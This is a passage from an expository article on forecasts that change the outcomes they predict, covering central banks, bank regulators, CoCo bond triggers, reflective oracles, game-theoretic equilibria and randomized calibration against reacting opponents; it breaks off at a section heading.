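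Perdomo likewise criticizes the 1954 papers for proving that a suitable forecast exists without explaining how to find it efficiently. His own algorithms learn from data to make forecasts that satisfy a form of calibration, even when reactions to the forecasts are discontinuous, but they choose the forecasts at random.

### When reactions are continuous

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the world normally satisfies their conditions. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, critics such as the sociologist Richard Henshel object that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies.

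Strictly speaking, the continuity condition fails even for elections, because votes come in whole numbers and a vote share can't change continuously. But if a million people vote and each has a slightly different threshold, the share moves in steps of one millionth. When f steps down across the diagonal, a forecast at that point is wrong by no more than the size of the step. In this election the pollster could get within 0.0001 percentage points, an error too small to matter to any pollster.

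Perdomo has an example with a slightly larger jump. The true chance is one percentage point above the announced one for announcements up to 0.5, and one percentage point below it for announcements over 0.5. Every announcement is therefore wrong, but only by one percentage point. For practical forecasting, then, what matters is the size of the jumps, and large ones tend to arise where a single person or rule decides the outcome.

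Schools provide a common case of a large jump. Perdomo notes that counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probability of success falls below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, and a particular pupil would graduate with probability 0.6 on her own or 0.8 with a tutor. No prediction is right, because any prediction below 0.7 gets her a tutor and raises her chance to 0.8, while any other prediction leaves her without one and her chance at 0.6. Having many pupils doesn't remove the jump, because each has her own prediction and the school applies the same cutoff to all of them.

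The school could restore continuity by giving tutoring hours in proportion to predicted risk. At least one self-consistent prediction would then exist for every pupil. But cutoffs appeal to institutions because they are easy to explain and check, and because some forms of help, such as a place in a special class, can't be divided.

### Central banks that follow private forecasts

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) argues that a central bank should not simply adjust interest rates until private forecasters predict inflation on target. These forecasters collectively know a great deal about the economy, which is why a bank might want to rely on them. But the paper concludes that strictly targeting their forecasts is typically inconsistent with any rational expectations equilibrium, meaning a situation in which the forecasters correctly anticipate what the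 bank will do.

Suppose the bank's inflation target is 2%, and higher oil prices would push inflation to 4% if the bank did nothing. The forecasters know about the price increase, but the bank learns of it only through their forecasts. If they predict 4%, the bank raises interest rates, inflation falls to 2%, and they are wrong. If they anticipate the bank's success and predict 2%, the bank sees no reason to act, inflation rises to 4%, and they are wrong again. When the bank always hits its target, the only correct forecast is 2%, and the bank can learn nothing about oil prices from that forecast.

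A less ambitious bank would make a correct forecast possible. Suppose it lowers inflation by one point for every point by which the forecasts exceed 2%. If the forecasters predict 3%, the bank lowers inflation from the original 4% to 3%, as predicted. If it responds nine times as strongly, the correct forecast is 2.2%. A stronger response brings inflation closer to the target but never all the way, because the bank acts only when forecasts exceed 2%. Stronger responses also make f steeper. Under the second rule, a forecast that misses 2.2% by 0.1 points produces inflation that misses it by 0.9 points in the opposite direction.

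Bernanke and Woodford warn that policies close to strict targeting are also likely to have undesirable properties, and that more general rules based on forecasts are particularly prone to indeterminacy, where any of several sets of expectations would prove correct if people held it. They think central banks can learn from private forecasts but must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

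In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty, and found a related problem that arises without a central bank. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Regulators who read share prices

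A share price is also a kind of published forecast, since it reflects what traders expect the company to be worth. Bank supervisors may watch it for early signs of trouble. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott examined how this can go wrong. If a regulator uses prices to decide when to intervene, traders allow for the expected intervention, and the price may reveal less about the bank.

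Suppose a regulator wants to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than $5 without help, and a rescue adds $2 to each share. Traders who expect a rescue will pay $6 for a weak bank's share that would otherwise be worth $4, the same price they would pay for a healthy bank's share that is worth $6 without help. A regulator who sees only the price can't tell the two banks apart. If he rescues both, he wastes help on the healthy one, and if he rescues neither, the traders have paid too much for the weak one.

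He could tell them apart with even a rough estimate of his own, such as an inspection accurate to within 50 cents. Bond and his co-authors concluded more generally that the better a regulator's own information is, the more he can learn from prices. A regulator therefore can't replace bank inspectors with stock prices.

### Bonds that convert at a market price

Some economists proposed replacing the regulator's decision with a fixed rule. Contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, are bank debt that turns into shares when a trigger is breached. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) explains that they are meant to give a bank new capital in a crisis, when raising it is hardest. A trigger based on the share price is forward-looking, but it may make the price less informative when the bank is in difficulty.

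Suppose the bonds convert whenever the share price is below $5, and conversion raises the value of each existing share by $2. Suppose also that a bank's shares would be worth $4 without conversion. If traders pay less than $5, the bonds convert and the shares are worth $6. If traders pay $5 or more, the bonds don't convert and the shares are worth $4. No price matches the value of the shares, and the same is true for any bank whose unconverted shares would be worth at least $3 but less than $5.

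If conversion instead lowers the value of existing shares by $2, because the bondholders receive shares on generous terms, the jump is in the other direction. A bank worth $6 a share without conversion then has two correct prices. At $6 the bonds do not convert, and at $4 they convert and make the shares worth $4. A rumour or a determined speculator might move the price from one to the other.

Trading in a real market continues even when no price is right. In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) had people trade in a laboratory to see what happens then. They compared three arrangements. In the first, conversion was automatic when the price crossed a threshold. In the second, a participant playing the regulator saw the prices and then decided whether to convert. In the third, the regulator also saw a prediction market,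 where people bet on whether conversion would take place. Such a market could in principle distinguish the two banks in the rescue example, since traders would bet on intervention for only one of them.

A 2012 Richmond Fed brief that Prescott co-wrote describes the experiments on the first two arrangements. They took place at Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010 and 2011, with 424 undergraduate volunteers. The regulator had no information except the prices. As the theory predicted, Davis and colleagues observed conversion errors under both the automatic trigger and the regulator. The markets were also inefficient.

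In a follow-up experiment by Davis and Prescott (2017), regulators made fewer errors than the automatic trigger when conversion lowered the value of existing shares, particularly if they had their own signal or incentives not to convert. When conversion raised the value of existing shares, the automatic trigger made fewer errors in those same two situations, and also when the regulator could delay. The second result is surprising because a trigger that raises share values can leave traders with no correct price. When no self-consistent price exists, the market is bound to get something wrong, but a human decision-maker won't necessarily do better.

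### A famous investor's forecast

A single forecaster can also move a market if enough people follow him. Suppose Warren Buffett, whose investments many others copy, announces that private equity has become a bad investment. His followers withdraw their money from private equity firms, which raise money to buy stakes in mostly unlisted companies. The firms lose value, so at first he appears to be right.

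But the firms now have less money to invest, so they back only their most promising companies. Suppose they previously had five equal investments returning 12%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 4%, an average of 8%. If they can now afford only the best three, the average rises to 10%. The announcement was therefore self-fulfilling as a forecast of the firms' value but self-defeating as a forecast of their returns. Someone who looked only at the returns would conclude that Buffett is a poor forecaster, even though the returns improved because people listened to him.

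A reaction function has to specify which outcome it describes and at what time. Money probably leaves gradually as Buffett's forecast becomes gloomier, since investors differ in how much they trust him and how easily they can withdraw. If so, some forecast of the average return would remain correct after publication. After several such episodes, investors might also learn the pattern and sell less readily. Voters may not get the same chance to learn when a politician warns of a flood and is accused of exaggerating because the new defences held, since there may never be a second flood.

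### Several answers, and none need be good

The fixed-point theorems guarantee at least one self-consistent prediction, but there may be several, as with the bank in danger of a run. In the most extreme case, every prediction is self-consistent. In Palacio-Vera's model, this happens when everyone fully believes the forecaster and is a tracker, someone who copies what they expect others to do. The forecaster is then always right, because the share of people who act is whatever share she predicts.

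Economists met the same difficulty in models with rational expectations. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* links the 1954 papers to the "sunspot" equilibria of the 1980s, in which an economy's path depends on a signal that matters only because people believe in it. If everyone believes that sunspots cause recessions, people may cut their spending when sunspots appear and so cause a recession. A forecaster needs some standard besides accuracy to choose among self-consistent predictions.

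Even a unique fixed point can be a poor forecast by the usual measures. In Perdomo's example, setting the true chance to exactly 0.5 for all announcements from 0.49 to 0.51 removes the small jump at 0.5. The function is then continuous, and 0.5 is its only fixed point. A forecaster who announces 0.5 has an average Brier penalty of 0.25, within 0.0001 of the worst that any announcement could earn. If she announces 0 instead, the true chance is 0.01, and so is her average penalty. This announcement is not self-consistent, but people who hear it know almost exactly what will happen.

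Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well. Learning means fitting predictions to the world as it is, and steering means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. Whether steering is welcome depends on the event. If the event is a bank failure, announcing 0 would save the bank and announcing 1 would ruin it, though both forecasts would receive the same penalty. A forecaster who only learns may never discover either possibility. If she announces 0.5 every time, the event happens half the time, so her records give her no reason to try another number.

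## Reflective oracles: random answers at the threshold

Kakutani's theorem makes 0.5 a correct forecast for the contrarian only if the contrarian acts randomly when it receives exactly 0.5, and the two-line program won't. Fallenstein and colleagues let the predictor randomize instead. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another and themselves. Because its answers can be random, the first of the four premises, that the predictor gives one definite answer, no longer holds. According to a footnote in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed the idea from earlier work by Paul Christiano.

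In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers a program's questions, with no account of how it finds the answers. A question to a reflective oracle names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether the probability that M returns 1 is greater than p. M may flip coins, and it may consult the same device. If M always finishes and returns 0 or 1, the device follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, the device answers 1, meaning yes.
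- If the probability is less than p, the device answers 0, meaning no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the device may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle uses fresh randomness for each answer, even when a program repeats a question. A table listing the probability that the answer is 1 for each question therefore describes the oracle completely.

Programs can find a probability from these answers by repeatedly halving an interval. If some program returns 1 with probability 0.3, the device answers 0 for a threshold of 0.5, 1 for 0.25 and 0 for 0.375, which places the probability between 0.25 and 0.375. The search still works when an answer is random. If the true probability is 0.5 and the first answer is a coin flip, the search closes in on 0.5 whether it continues in the upper or the lower half.

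### The liar program

O(M, p) denotes the device's answer. The contrarian is then the program M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), which queries the device on whether M will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5 and returns the opposite of the answer. Kleene's method gives the program the copy of its own text that it needs for this query.

Let x be the probability that the device answers 1. M returns 1 exactly when the device answers 0, so it returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, M would return 1 more than half the time, and the device would always have to answer 1, so x would be 1. If x were above 0.5, the device would always have to answer 0, so x would be 0. Only x = 0.5 is consistent. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule lets the device answer at random. Other programs can require a different probability, such as x = 0.3 for a program that returns the opposite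 digit when the threshold is 0.7.

M still does the opposite of the answer it reads on every run, returning 0 if the answer is 1. Anyone who took that answer as a forecast of the run would always be wrong. The device is right only about the probability that M returns 1, which comes from the device's own coin flips. A bystander who asks the same question separately gets an independent answer, which matches M's output half the time.

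### Trying to break it

An obvious attack is for M to ask O(M, 0.5) twice, because random answers will sometimes disagree, and return 1 only if both answers are 0. Even odds no longer work, because M would return 1 with probability 0.25 and the device would have to answer 0 every time. If the device instead answers 1 with probability x, independently each time, M returns 1 with probability (1 − x)². Setting this equal to 0.5 gives x = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, so the device may answer at random.

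Other ways of combining the answers fail too. If M returns 1 unless both answers are 1, the consistent probability is about 0.707. If M asks ten times and returns 1 only if all ten answers are 0, the consistent probability is about 0.067.

M could also be designed to estimate the odds and then contradict them. Suppose it queries the oracle a thousand times and returns 1 if fewer than 300 of the answers are 1. With odds of 0.2 it would almost certainly return 1, and with odds of 0.4 it would almost certainly return 0. Between the two, its probability of returning 1 falls steeply but continuously, and it passes 0.5 when the odds are very close to 0.3, so those odds are consistent.

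A more complicated program uses two thresholds. It first asks whether its probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.4, and returns 1 if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, it asks whether the probability is greater than 0.6, and returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The program therefore returns 1 if the answers put its probability below 0.4 or between 0.4 and 0.6, and returns 0 if they put it above 0.6, so it contradicts the answers in each case. The device can still answer consistently if the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.6. It must then answer yes to the first question, but may answer the second at random. If it answers yes to the second with probability 0.4, the program returns 1 with probability 0.6, as required.

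### Why a consistent setting exists

All these attacks fail because the program's probability of returning 1 cannot jump as the device's odds change. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if there is a limit on how many questions a program asks, this probability is a polynomial in those odds, and polynomials have no jumps. The polynomial is the sum of the probabilities of all the answer sequences that lead the program to return 1. For the two-question liar, it is 1 − 2x + x². The contrarian could jump at 0.5 because it read a number. These programs read only random answers, and a tiny change in the odds makes only a tiny change in how likely any set of answers is.

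If a program asks only one question about itself, even repeatedly, the intermediate value theorem is enough to show that consistent odds exist. Let h(x) be the probability that the program returns 1 when the odds are x, and let p be the threshold in its question. If h(0) is at most p, then odds of 0 are consistent. If h(1) is at least p, then odds of 1 are consistent. Otherwise h starts above p and ends below it, so h(x) equals p for some x in between. The rules permit any odds when h(x) equals p, so odds of x are consistent.

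A device for all programs has to get every entry in its table right at once, including those for programs that ask about each other. There are infinitely many entries, so Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions, which Ky Fan published in 1952. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any table that lists odds for every question and also a claimed probability of returning 1 for every program. The table may be completely wrong.
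2. Revise the odds using the claims. The new odds are 1 if the claim for M is above p and 0 if it is below p. If it equals p, any odds are permitted, so a table can have many permitted revisions.
3. Revise each claim by looking one step ahead in the program. A program about to return 1 gets a claim of 1, and one about to return 0 gets 0. A program about to flip a coin gets the average of the claims for its two possible continuations. A program about to consult the device gets a similar average, weighted by the odds in the table.
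4. Check the theorem's conditions. The average of two permitted revisions is also permitted. And if a sequence of tables has claims for M that approach a value above p, those claims are eventually above p themselves, so the revised odds are eventually 1, and so is their limit.
5. The theorem then provides a table that is one of its own permitted revisions. Its odds obey the three rules. Its claims agree with every step of every program, which makes them correct for any program that finishes.

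Since the device itself chooses the odds at each threshold, it needs no cooperation from the programs that consult it.

Some programs may run forever, and the proof covers them with slightly weaker rules. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The device may treat the program's probability of returning 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.7, as if it had divided the remaining 0.4 between the two outputs. It must still answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7.

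### What a program must not see

The proof would fail if programs could read the odds directly. Suppose M could look up x in the table, return 1 if x is below 0.5, and return 0 otherwise. M would then be deterministic, and no value of x would be consistent, just as no announcement was correct for the contrarian. So a reflective oracle does not help a forecaster who must publish a probability that her opponent reads exactly.

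The same argument shows that no ordinary program can do the device's job. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a version of it. Suppose an ordinary program could calculate the device's odds to within one third. M could run that program on the question O(M, 0.5), then return 0 if the result was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. M's output would be certain, so the device's true odds would have to be 0 or 1. An estimate within one third is accurate enough to tell 0 from 1, so M would always do the opposite of what the device answered. The device would then be wrong, so no such program can exist.

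### Matching Pennies

If two programs play Matching Pennies by simulating each other, neither finishes. A reflective oracle lets each choose its move with a single query instead. Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a helper program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the player's expected payoffs, between 0 and 1, from actions 1 and 0. This probability is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better, so the player queries the oracle on whether it is above 0.5 and uses the answer as its move.

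Let action 1 be heads. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability t, the first player's expected winnings are t from heads and 1 − t from tails, so the first player's helper returns 1 with probability t. If the first player shows heads with probability s, the second player's helper returns 1 with probability 1 − s. If t were above 0.5, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and t would be 0, a contradiction. A value of t below 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction, so t must be 0.5. The same reasoning shows that s must be 0.5.

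These are the probabilities in the game's only Nash equilibrium, the situation where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Each player takes the better action, and when the two are equally good, the device's coin flip decides, so the players randomize without being programmed to. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players with two actions each, the players' moves form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the device answers their questions by the three rules. Games with more actions require only a series of such comparisons.

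The odds depend on the payoffs. If the first player wins only 0.5 for matching tails, heads is worth t, the probability that the second player shows heads, and tails is worth 0.5(1 − t). These are equal when t is one third, so the second player now shows heads a third of the time, although its own payoffs have not changed.

This result depends on the assumption that the answers are independent. Suppose the device used the same coin flip for both players' questions. Each player would still show heads half the time, and each question taken alone would still have a correct answer. But the pennies would match in every round, so the second player would always lose.

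One can also use games to build part of a reflective oracle. For any finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give the right odds, provided the programs involved ask only about that set and only a limited number of times. The two-question liar needs five players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 represents the device's odds. Two more players copy that probability to supply two independent answers. Each copier plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an opponent who gains if the copy is inexact. In equilibrium, the main player chooses 1 with probability 0.293.

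The device lets players form consistent expectations of each other, but it doesn't determine how they should reason from those expectations. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fallenstein's players judge an action only by what it causes, so they defect even against an exact copy of themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same device for agents that also predict their own actions. These agents treat their own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents will cooperate, so they can cooperate with a copy.

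### Many oracles

The three rules allow more than one reflective oracle. The bank whose chance of failure is 0.05 when depositors are calm and 0.95 when they run can be written as a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of failure is greater than 0.5. The program then fails with probability 0.95 if the answer is yes and 0.05 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program fails with probability 0.05 + 0.9x. Values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for x are all consistent with the rules, and they give failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the same three self-consistent predictions as before. Different reflective oracles give different predictions, and the definition does not favour 0.05, the one that keeps depositors calm.

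Reflective oracles can give different answers even to programs that never query them about themselves. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a program that queries the oracle about whether a fair coin lands heads with probability greater than 0.5, then returns the opposite of the answer. The coin's probability of heads is exactly at the threshold, so the oracle may answer yes with any probability. The program's probability of returning 1 can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the oracle.

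### Approaching the device in the limit

The 2015 existence proof gives no procedure for finding the table. Leike and colleagues supplied one by proving that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce, for every entry in the table, a series of guesses that converges on the right value, although in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

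The program lists all questions in a fixed order and works in stages. At stage k it builds a table that gives each of the first k questions a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the results already break one of the rules. If they don't, it moves to stage k+1, where it adds a question and may change each earlier probability by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no table it can build this way passes the check, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program returns to any stage only finitely often, and every probability converges.

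A contrarian can run this search too, but it can contradict only a preliminary guess. Suppose it runs the search for a million stages, reads the current odds for its own question and does the opposite. It is then an ordinary program with a definite output, which the search eventually reports correctly.

Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use reflective oracles to solve Turing's problem of deciding, in general, whether other programs ever stop. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs return. Suppose one program runs a second and returns 1 if the second stops. If the second never stops, the first returns nothing, and the oracle may answer exactly as if it had returned 1.

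*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers limit-computability a real advantage. It compares AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in, with a version that uses a reflective oracle. That version can model environments that contain agents like itself, and has a better computability result than anyone has shown for the original. The main drawback, which the paper calls serious, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. A forecaster with a deadline gets only a preliminary guess, with no measure of its error.

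### Learning to predict other players

In Matching Pennies, each player's helper program contained the other player's text, but real players usually have to learn how others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players who repeat a game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, as long as each initially gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

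This condition is hard to meet for a large class of strategies, because the best reply to all of them is usually more complex than any of them and so falls outside the class. Leike gives a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class.

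Reflective oracles allow a much larger class, which contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can play. A player who is uncertain which of these strategies the others are using can use the oracle to work out a best reply, so the best reply is in the class too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) improves and extends the 2016 solution built on this idea. Its main theorem is about strategies that ordinary programs can approximate in the limit. In any computable game, and for any margin ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply to the others approaches 1 as play continues.

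The players need not know the rules at the start, or even that other players exist. They use Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The randomness makes them explore. A player who always took the action that seemed best might never try one it wrongly believed to be dangerous, and so might never learn that it was safe.

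An earlier impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young relies on breaking exact ties. A rational player randomizes in Matching Pennies only if heads and tails have exactly equal value. If a small random amount drawn from a continuous range is added to each payoff, exact ties almost never happen. The players then stop randomizing, and either they fail to predict each other or they pass up a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their own theorem doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also create ties, because its treatment of programs that never finish can be set to shift the players' beliefs until heads and tails have exactly equal value.

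Wyeth and colleagues find it harder to defend another assumption, that all players use the same reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Under one reflective oracle everyone keeps left, and under another everyone keeps right. If the drivers use different oracles, they crash, even though both oracles meet the definition. They suggest that a shared oracle may be more plausible for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

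### Predicting a sequence that depends on the predictions

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It combines the predictions of every program that might be generating the sequence, giving more weight to shorter programs. Its predictions are harder to compute than those of any program it includes. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that this can stop it from learning a very simple rule. They built a sequence in which every second digit repeats the one before, and used the method's predictions to choose the other digits. At infinitely many of the repeats, the method did not give the correct digit a probability close to 1.

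In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a version of Solomonoff induction with access to a reflective oracle does learn such rules. The main theorem covers any computable rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next digit is 1. The limits may be 0 and 1 where the rule doesn't constrain the digit, as with the freely chosen digits in the 2011 sequence. If the true probabilities stay within the limits, the predicted probabilities almost surely converge to within them, however the rest of the sequence is generated.

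The theorem also bounds the total error. Let d be the distance by which a prediction falls outside the limits, K the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C a fixed constant. The expected sum of d² over the infinite sequence is at most (K + C)(ln 2)/2. If K + C were 100, the expected sum would be at most about 35, so the expected number of predictions that miss by more than 0.1 would be below 3,500.

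The proof compares the predictor with a rival that copies its predictions but moves any that fall outside the limits to the nearest permitted value. Programs with the device can compute the predictor's probabilities, so this rival is already among the predictor's hypotheses. The predictor can never do much worse than any of its hypotheses, which bounds how far its predictions can fall outside the limits. The argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because its hypotheses may not include one that copies its own predictions.

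A second theorem shows that there is such a predictor whose probabilities contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in its class. This predictor gives every finite sequence at least a third of the probability that the original predictor gives it. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor's probabilities also allow this reconstruction.

Kusum also proves a form of continuous calibration, a standard that pools cases with nearly equal forecasts before comparing them with outcomes. The result holds for every sequence, even if the contrarian chooses each digit after reading the exact forecast. If the forecasts fell below 0.4 infinitely often, the corresponding digits would all be 1, and the predictor would fail the test. The same argument applies to forecasts above 0.6, or at any other fixed distance from 0.5. The forecasts must therefore converge to 0.5, and the digits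 must be 1 about half the time. Each forecast is still wrong about the next digit's probability, which is always 0 or 1, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out over the long run.

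## Random forecasts against an opponent who reacts

No forecast for a single day can be right about the contrarian, but a forecaster might still be calibrated over many days if the long-run frequencies match the probabilities she forecasts. Against an opponent who reacts to her, this depends on whether she is allowed to choose her forecasts at random and on when he sees them.

### Rain whenever the forecast is below 50%

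In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid studied Bayesian forecasters, who start with a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days and update it as the days pass. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated. He doubted that any starting probabilities could make her calibrated on every sequence, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. Suppose the chance of rain is x + 0.5 when her forecast x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x when it is higher. A forecast of 0.3 then makes the chance of rain 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.3. No forecast equals the chance of rain it produces, so whichever forecast she repeats, the share of wet days settles at a different number.

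Under Oakes's rule, a forecast of 0.501 makes the chance of rain 0.499, so a forecaster who repeats it misses by only 0.002. The contrarian's rule prevents this by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. On the days given any particular forecast, the observed frequency of rain is then either 1 or 0, so every forecast misses it by at least 0.5. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, cite Dawid's comments on Oakes's paper for this argument and trace it back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

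Every deterministic forecasting method has a fixed sequence of wet and dry days that defeats it, even though the weather doesn't react to the forecasts. Each forecast follows from the weather so far, so anyone who knows the method can write out the whole sequence before the first day. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) reports a stronger result by the statistician Mark Schervish, that each method has uncountably many such sequences. The methods fail on them even if the test sorts forecasts into just two groups, those below 0.5 and the rest. A Bayesian forecaster assigns a combined probability of zero to all the sequences that defeat her.

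### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that, by randomizing, a forecaster can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does. She doesn't need to know anything about the weather. The guarantee holds with high probability, since her random draws might be unlucky.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. The theorem covers games in which two players each have finitely many options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a player can keep her average loss down to some level whenever her opponent must first announce the probability with which he will choose each option. Then she can also choose probabilities that keep her average loss down to that level when she must announce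 first. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player who shows heads with probability one half breaks even on average, even if her opponent knows that probability.

Suppose the forecaster's loss is her calibration error over a fixed number of days, and her forecasts are restricted to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the opponent had to announce how he would choose the weather, she could work out the chance of rain each day and forecast it to the nearest tenth. Over many days, the frequencies of rain would almost certainly be close to her forecasts. By the theorem, she then has a way of randomizing that does about as well against every opponent.

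The proof doesn't give her a practical method, because she would have to assign probabilities to complete plans, each specifying what to forecast after every possible history. A three-day game has only seven histories but more than 19 million plans.

### Offsetting past errors

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) reduce the problem to one day at a time. In forecast hedging, the forecaster picks her odds so that today's error tends to offset her past errors.

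For each forecast x, let e(x) be the share of wet days among the days when she forecast x, minus x. A positive e(x) means it rained more often than she said. Let a be 1 if it rains today and 0 if it doesn't, so that today's error is a − x. The product e(x)(a − x) is positive if today's error adds to the past error and negative if it offsets it. She wants to choose her forecast at random, with odds that keep the average of this product close to zero whether or not it rains. The minimax theorem guarantees that such odds exist, because if the opponent had to announce the chance of rain first, she could forecast that number, and both her error and the product would average zero.

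For yes-or-no events, she can find the odds with simple arithmetic. It can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days, so e(0) is never negative and e(1) is never positive. If some forecast on the grid has an error of exactly zero, she uses it. Otherwise, some forecast with a positive error is directly below one with a negative error, and she chooses randomly between those two, with odds that make the average past error zero.

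Suppose she has forecast 0.4 on 20 days, of which 11 were wet, and 0.5 on 20 days, of which 8 were wet. The errors are 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15 and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10. All her lower forecasts have positive errors, so this is the pair she uses. She draws 0.4 with probability 0.10/(0.15 + 0.10) = 0.4, and 0.5 with probability 0.6. The average past error is then 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0. After today, the error for the forecast she drew will be one of these:

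| Forecast drawn | Error before today | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.071 | −0.119 |

Rain makes the record for 0.4 worse and the record for 0.5 better, and a dry day does the reverse. The average product is the same either way:

- If it rains: 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.006.
- If it stays dry: −0.4 × 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.006.

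If she had simply announced 0.4, rain would have made the product 0.09, fifteen times as large. The leftover 0.006 comes from the gap between 0.4 and 0.5, and shrinks on a finer grid. Foster and Hart prove that on a grid with N steps, the expected calibration error is at most 1/(2N) in the long run, which is 0.05 for steps of a tenth. No method can guarantee less on the same grid, because if it rains at random on 5% of days, the two nearest forecasts, 0 and 0.1, both miss by 0.05.

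### The odds and the draw

The opponent in this example may know the forecaster's method, her records and the odds for today's draw, but he can't tell whether today's weather will count towards the record for 0.4 or the one for 0.5. If he learns the result of the draw before he fixes the weather, he can make it rain after 0.4 and keep it dry after 0.5, which increases the error in both cases.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call a forecast leaky if the opponent knows its value before he acts. When forecasts leak, an opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50% again causes a calibration error of at least 0.5, however the forecaster drew them. Deterministic forecasts always leak, because the opponent can calculate them. So do forecasts that a computer draws "at random" from a formula, if the opponent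 knows the formula and its starting value.

A calibrated forecaster can publish the odds she uses to choose a forecast, but she must hide the number she draws, because she has to match outcomes to the particular numbers she drew. A reflective oracle must hide its odds instead, though programs may read its random answers.

In Vovk and Shafer's version of the game, the random number generator produces the forecast after the weather is known, and they concede that this makes it awkward to call the number a forecast. They then show that the forecast can come first, provided the weather does not respond to it. Rain meets this condition, but voters who have read the poll do not. A pollster who picks a number at random between 48% and 52% and publishes it before the election is no better off than one who chose it without randomizing. Randomness therefore protects a forecaster from people who study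 her method only if they can't read her forecast in time to act on it.

Foster and Hart's 2018 paper constructs deterministic forecasts that stay calibrated even if the opponent sees them before acting, under a weaker standard of calibration that pools nearly equal forecasts. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes how sensitive the impossibility argument is to small changes in the definition of calibration.

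### Random rounding and its limit

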